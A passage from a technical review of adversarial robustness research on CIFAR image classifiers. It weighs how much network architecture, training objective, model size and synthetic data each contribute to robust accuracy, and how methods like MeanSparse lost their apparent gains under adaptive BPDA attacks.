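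Debenedetti and colleagues tried to rank the factors using their 320 CIFAR-10 networks. They fitted a gradient-boosted regression, which sums many small decision trees, to 70% of the networks to predict accuracy under AutoAttack from six settings: the number of parameters, synthetic data, activation, objective, number of attack steps and weight averaging. It predicted the accuracy of the remaining networks well. The three most important settings were synthetic data, the objective and the number of parameters. The objective and weight averaging made a large difference in networks trained without synthetic data, but they mattered less, and network size mattered more, when synthetic data was used.

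The ranking seems to put the objective on a par with network size, but feature importance isn't a gain in percentage points. For this kind of model, it usually measures how much the squared prediction error falls when the trees split the networks by a given setting. This has several consequences:

- **Large effects look even larger.** A setting that changes accuracy by 6 points in half the networks explains four times as much variance as one that changes it by 3.
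- **The options matter.** The team tried four network sizes and at most a million synthetic images. A wider range of either would have raised its importance.
- **Shared effects have no clear owner.** If size helps mainly when there is synthetic data, the trees can credit the benefit to either setting.
- **Some settings changed together.** Weight averaging always came with 400 epochs instead of 100, so the ranking can't separate it from longer training.

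The ranking also covers very little about architecture, only size and one choice of activation, and leaves out the type of block and the balance between stages. The tested options multiply to exactly 320 combinations, so the team apparently trained one network for each. Subtracting the average accuracy of the 160 networks trained with the standard objective from that of the 160 trained with TRADES would give the objective's average effect in points, which would be more useful here than an importance score.

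### The failed reproduction

One of the 320 runs was an attempt to reproduce a 2021 result. It used a WRN-70-16 with GELU, ten-step TRADES, a million synthetic images, 400 epochs and weight averaging. The original paper reported 63.58% under AutoAttack, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%. They had written their own training code, following the published descriptions and code, and they rechecked their settings without finding the cause. The original may have used a different activation, since the same group's 2020 networks used SiLU, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.7 points.

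The unexplained difference is larger than the gain from TRADES, weight averaging or SiLU alone. Comparing results from different laboratories therefore isn't a reliable way to attribute a gain of one or two points to a particular change, even when the papers describe the same recipe. Much of the leaderboard history consists of such comparisons. The problem affects claims about architecture and objectives equally.

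### Can a better block matter as much as a better objective?

Huang, Lu and colleagues argue that architecture can affect robustness as much as the training method, if not more. Their strongest evidence is a redesigned residual block. They made four changes to the ordinary Wide ResNet block:

1. A bottleneck block first reduces the number of channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, then applies a 3 × 3 convolution, and then expands the channels again.
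2. Aggregated convolution splits the 3 × 3 convolution into four parallel groups.
3. Hierarchical convolution splits the channels into eight parts and feeds the output of each part into the next, so later parts respond to a larger area of the image.
4. Residual squeeze-and-excitation rescales the channels, as ordinary squeeze-and-excitation does, but adds a shortcut around that step.

Each addition was tested in a network the size of WRN-70-16, trained with TRADES for 100 epochs. Computation stayed within 2% of the original. The C&W attack used 40 steps.

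| Block | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 C&W | CIFAR-100 C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 267 million | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% | 27.24% |
| Bottleneck | 265 million | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% | 28.61% |
| With aggregated convolution | 265 million | 85.47% | 57.50% | 55.53% | 28.80% |
| With hierarchical convolution | 262 million | 86.29% | 59.48% | 56.94% | 29.65% |
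| With residual squeeze-and-excitation | 270 million | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% | 29.91% |

The full block raised accuracy under C&W on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 points, with hierarchical convolution contributing the most. All the networks used ReLU, so none of this gain comes from a smoother activation. Ordinary squeeze-and-excitation, without the extra shortcut, lowered accuracy under C&W by about half a point. Peng and colleagues later suggested that its internal layer was too narrow. In their tests on Wide ResNets, robustness was higher when that layer was wider.

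Huang, Lu and colleagues then combined the block with their rule for dividing depth and width. At roughly equal computation, the resulting networks beat ordinary Wide ResNets by 2.8 to 3.5 points under AutoAttack, while going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 gained only 1.1 points in the same experiments. The block alone gained about 3 points and the scaling rule alone about 2.5, but together they gained only about 3.5, so their benefits overlap considerably.

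### Architecture and objective can claim the same gain

Two studies trained ordinary and redesigned versions of WRN-28-10 with both the standard objective and TRADES, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Study | Test attack | Ordinary, standard objective | Ordinary, TRADES | Redesigned, standard objective | Redesigned, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | AutoAttack | 48.45% | 51.79% | 51.96% | 52.10% |
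| Huang, Lu and colleagues | C&W | 50.97% | 53.15% | 56.06% | 55.72% |

In Peng and colleagues' results, TRADES alone gained 3.3 points and the redesign alone gained 3.5, but both together gained only 3.7. The redesign accounts for 96% of the combined gain if it is counted first, but only 8% if TRADES is counted first. In the other study, the redesign alone gained 5.1 points and TRADES alone gained 2.2, and adding TRADES to the redesigned network slightly lowered its accuracy.

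These figures support Huang, Lu and colleagues' claim for the objectives and short training runs they tested. But part of the gain may come from weak baselines. Peng and colleagues' ordinary network, trained with the standard objective, scored 48.45%, more than two points below the average Gowal and colleagues measured for the same architecture and objective.

The redesign also helps less when training is better. Huang, Lu and colleagues' smallest network scored 1.9 points higher than a published WRN-28-10 when trained with 400 epochs, weight averaging and stronger augmentation, but no extra images. Under the same conditions, their largest scored 1.0 points higher than a WRN-70-16. With 500,000 extra images, their smallest network beat Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 by 0.9 points. Huang, Lu and colleagues' largest entry on RobustBench scored 65.79%, just below the 65.88% of Gowal and colleagues'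 WRN-70-16.

The advantage from architecture can become small, as it did in Peng and colleagues' 2023 record. With 50 million synthetic images, redesigning WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.07%. If these large networks vary between runs as much as WRN-28-10 does, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, so a 0.38-point gain could easily be chance. The gain was 1.4 points under PGD-20, but most of it disappeared under AutoAttack.

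Recent changes to the training objective have raised top leaderboard scores just as little. A WRN-28-10 trained on 20 million synthetic images scored 67.31% with TRADES and 67.73% with its variant DKL.

The gains from size and design also overlap. When Peng and colleagues trained on a million synthetic images, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 gained 3.4 points, redesigning WRN-28-10 gained 3.5, and doing both gained only 4.7. The redesigned WRN-28-10 therefore slightly outperformed the standard WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters.

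The current record network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, uses none of these redesigned blocks. They chose the ordinary Wide ResNet because it is widely used in this research, and their main change to the 2016 design was to use SiLU. They had also shown that a much smaller network did better than the previous record network with the same training computation.

### MeanSparse and other gains that disappeared

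MeanSparse, a 2024 method, modifies a trained network around its activation functions, replacing values close to a channel's average with the average itself. The idea is that the network hardly needs these small variations, but an attacker can exploit them.

At first, the method seemed to set new records. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operation is flat near the average, so the attack gets no gradient through it there, which is a typical cause of gradient masking.

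Athalye and colleagues had already described a workaround called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It leaves the forward pass unchanged and uses the slope of a better-behaved function in the backward pass, as Xie and colleagues did in their backward-pass experiment. RobustBench lists results for AutoAttack's two PGD attacks with BPDA on CIFAR-10, and one on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and original network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
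|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, redesigned WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three modified networks scored lower than their originals, so there is no longer evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness. This doesn't prove that it reduces robustness, because the modified networks faced an attack designed for them and the originals mostly did not.

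AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of two earlier architectural changes. One network, whose activation function kept only the largest values in each layer, had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.4% under stronger versions of the attacks. Another added a block based on differential equations to a WRN-70-16 and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack in 2021, which would have been a record by almost five points. Perturbations made for the original network, without that block, cut the score to 64.20%.

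Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to particular defences, and the leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy found so far. Tailored attacks matter most for unusual architectures, because a standard attack may fail on a new component for reasons unrelated to robustness. This is less likely with SiLU and larger Wide ResNets because their gradients remain usable.

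### Does adversarial training hide the effect of architecture?

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, object that studies such as those of Huang, Lu and colleagues examine only adversarially trained networks. In their view, this makes it hard to tell how much robustness comes from the architecture itself. A block might help because it resists perturbations, or only because it makes adversarial training easier.

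One study used an evolutionary search to find convolutional networks that resist attack after ordinary training. The search rewarded both clean accuracy and accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, a weak one-step attack. After longer ordinary training, the best network classified 93% of clean images correctly, and it still classified 47% of those correctly under this attack.

The weakness of the attack is a serious limitation. Valentim and colleagues used it partly because a stronger one would probably have reduced every candidate's accuracy to almost zero, leaving no basis for choosing between them. An ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, for example, scores 0.0% on RobustBench. Resistance to the weak attack after ordinary training didn't lead to a strong leaderboard result. When they trained their best network adversarially, it reached only about 40% under AutoAttack, less than the 2017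 network.

Their objection is still correct about what the other studies measure, because a gain in an adversarially trained network combines the architecture's effect on the function with its effect on training. The backward-pass experiment with ReLU showed that the effect on training can be substantial by itself. This distinction matters a great deal for explaining why a block works, but it matters little for the leaderboard, where every competitive entry uses adversarial training and the practical question is which network performs best after it.

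### How large is architecture's share?

A rough estimate can separate the effect of a network's size from that of its design. The record network grew from 46 million parameters in 2017 to 366 million in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicts that this growth would add 2.8 points with the same amount of data. In the experiments above, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, a slightly smaller increase, added between 1.1 and 3.4 points. The current record's only design change is SiLU, which added 1.1 points when Gowal and colleagues trained with extra images.

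| Source of the gain | Points | Share of the 29.7-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 1.1 to 3.4 | 4% to 11% |
| Network design (SiLU) | About 1.1 | About 4% |
| TRADES instead of the standard objective | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0% to 4% |
| Weight averaging | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2% to 5% |
| Better settings for the standard objective | About 7 | About 23% |
| Remainder, mostly extra images | 16 to 20 | 54% to 67% |

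By this estimate, architecture accounts for 8% to 15% of the rise, and size for at least half of that share. The remainder also includes the effects of changes such as augmentation and all interactions between the factors. For example, if larger networks were needed to benefit from 300 million images, some of the remainder is due to size as much as to data.

Architecture's share is larger when training uses only CIFAR-10's own images. The best such result that Huang, Lu and colleagues list is their own 61.10%, 17.1 points above the 2017 network. Size accounts for about 2.6 points of that gain (15%), judging by the difference between a WRN-28-10 and a WRN-70-16 trained with the same earlier recipe. Their redesign adds another 1.0 point (6%), bringing architecture's total share to about a fifth.
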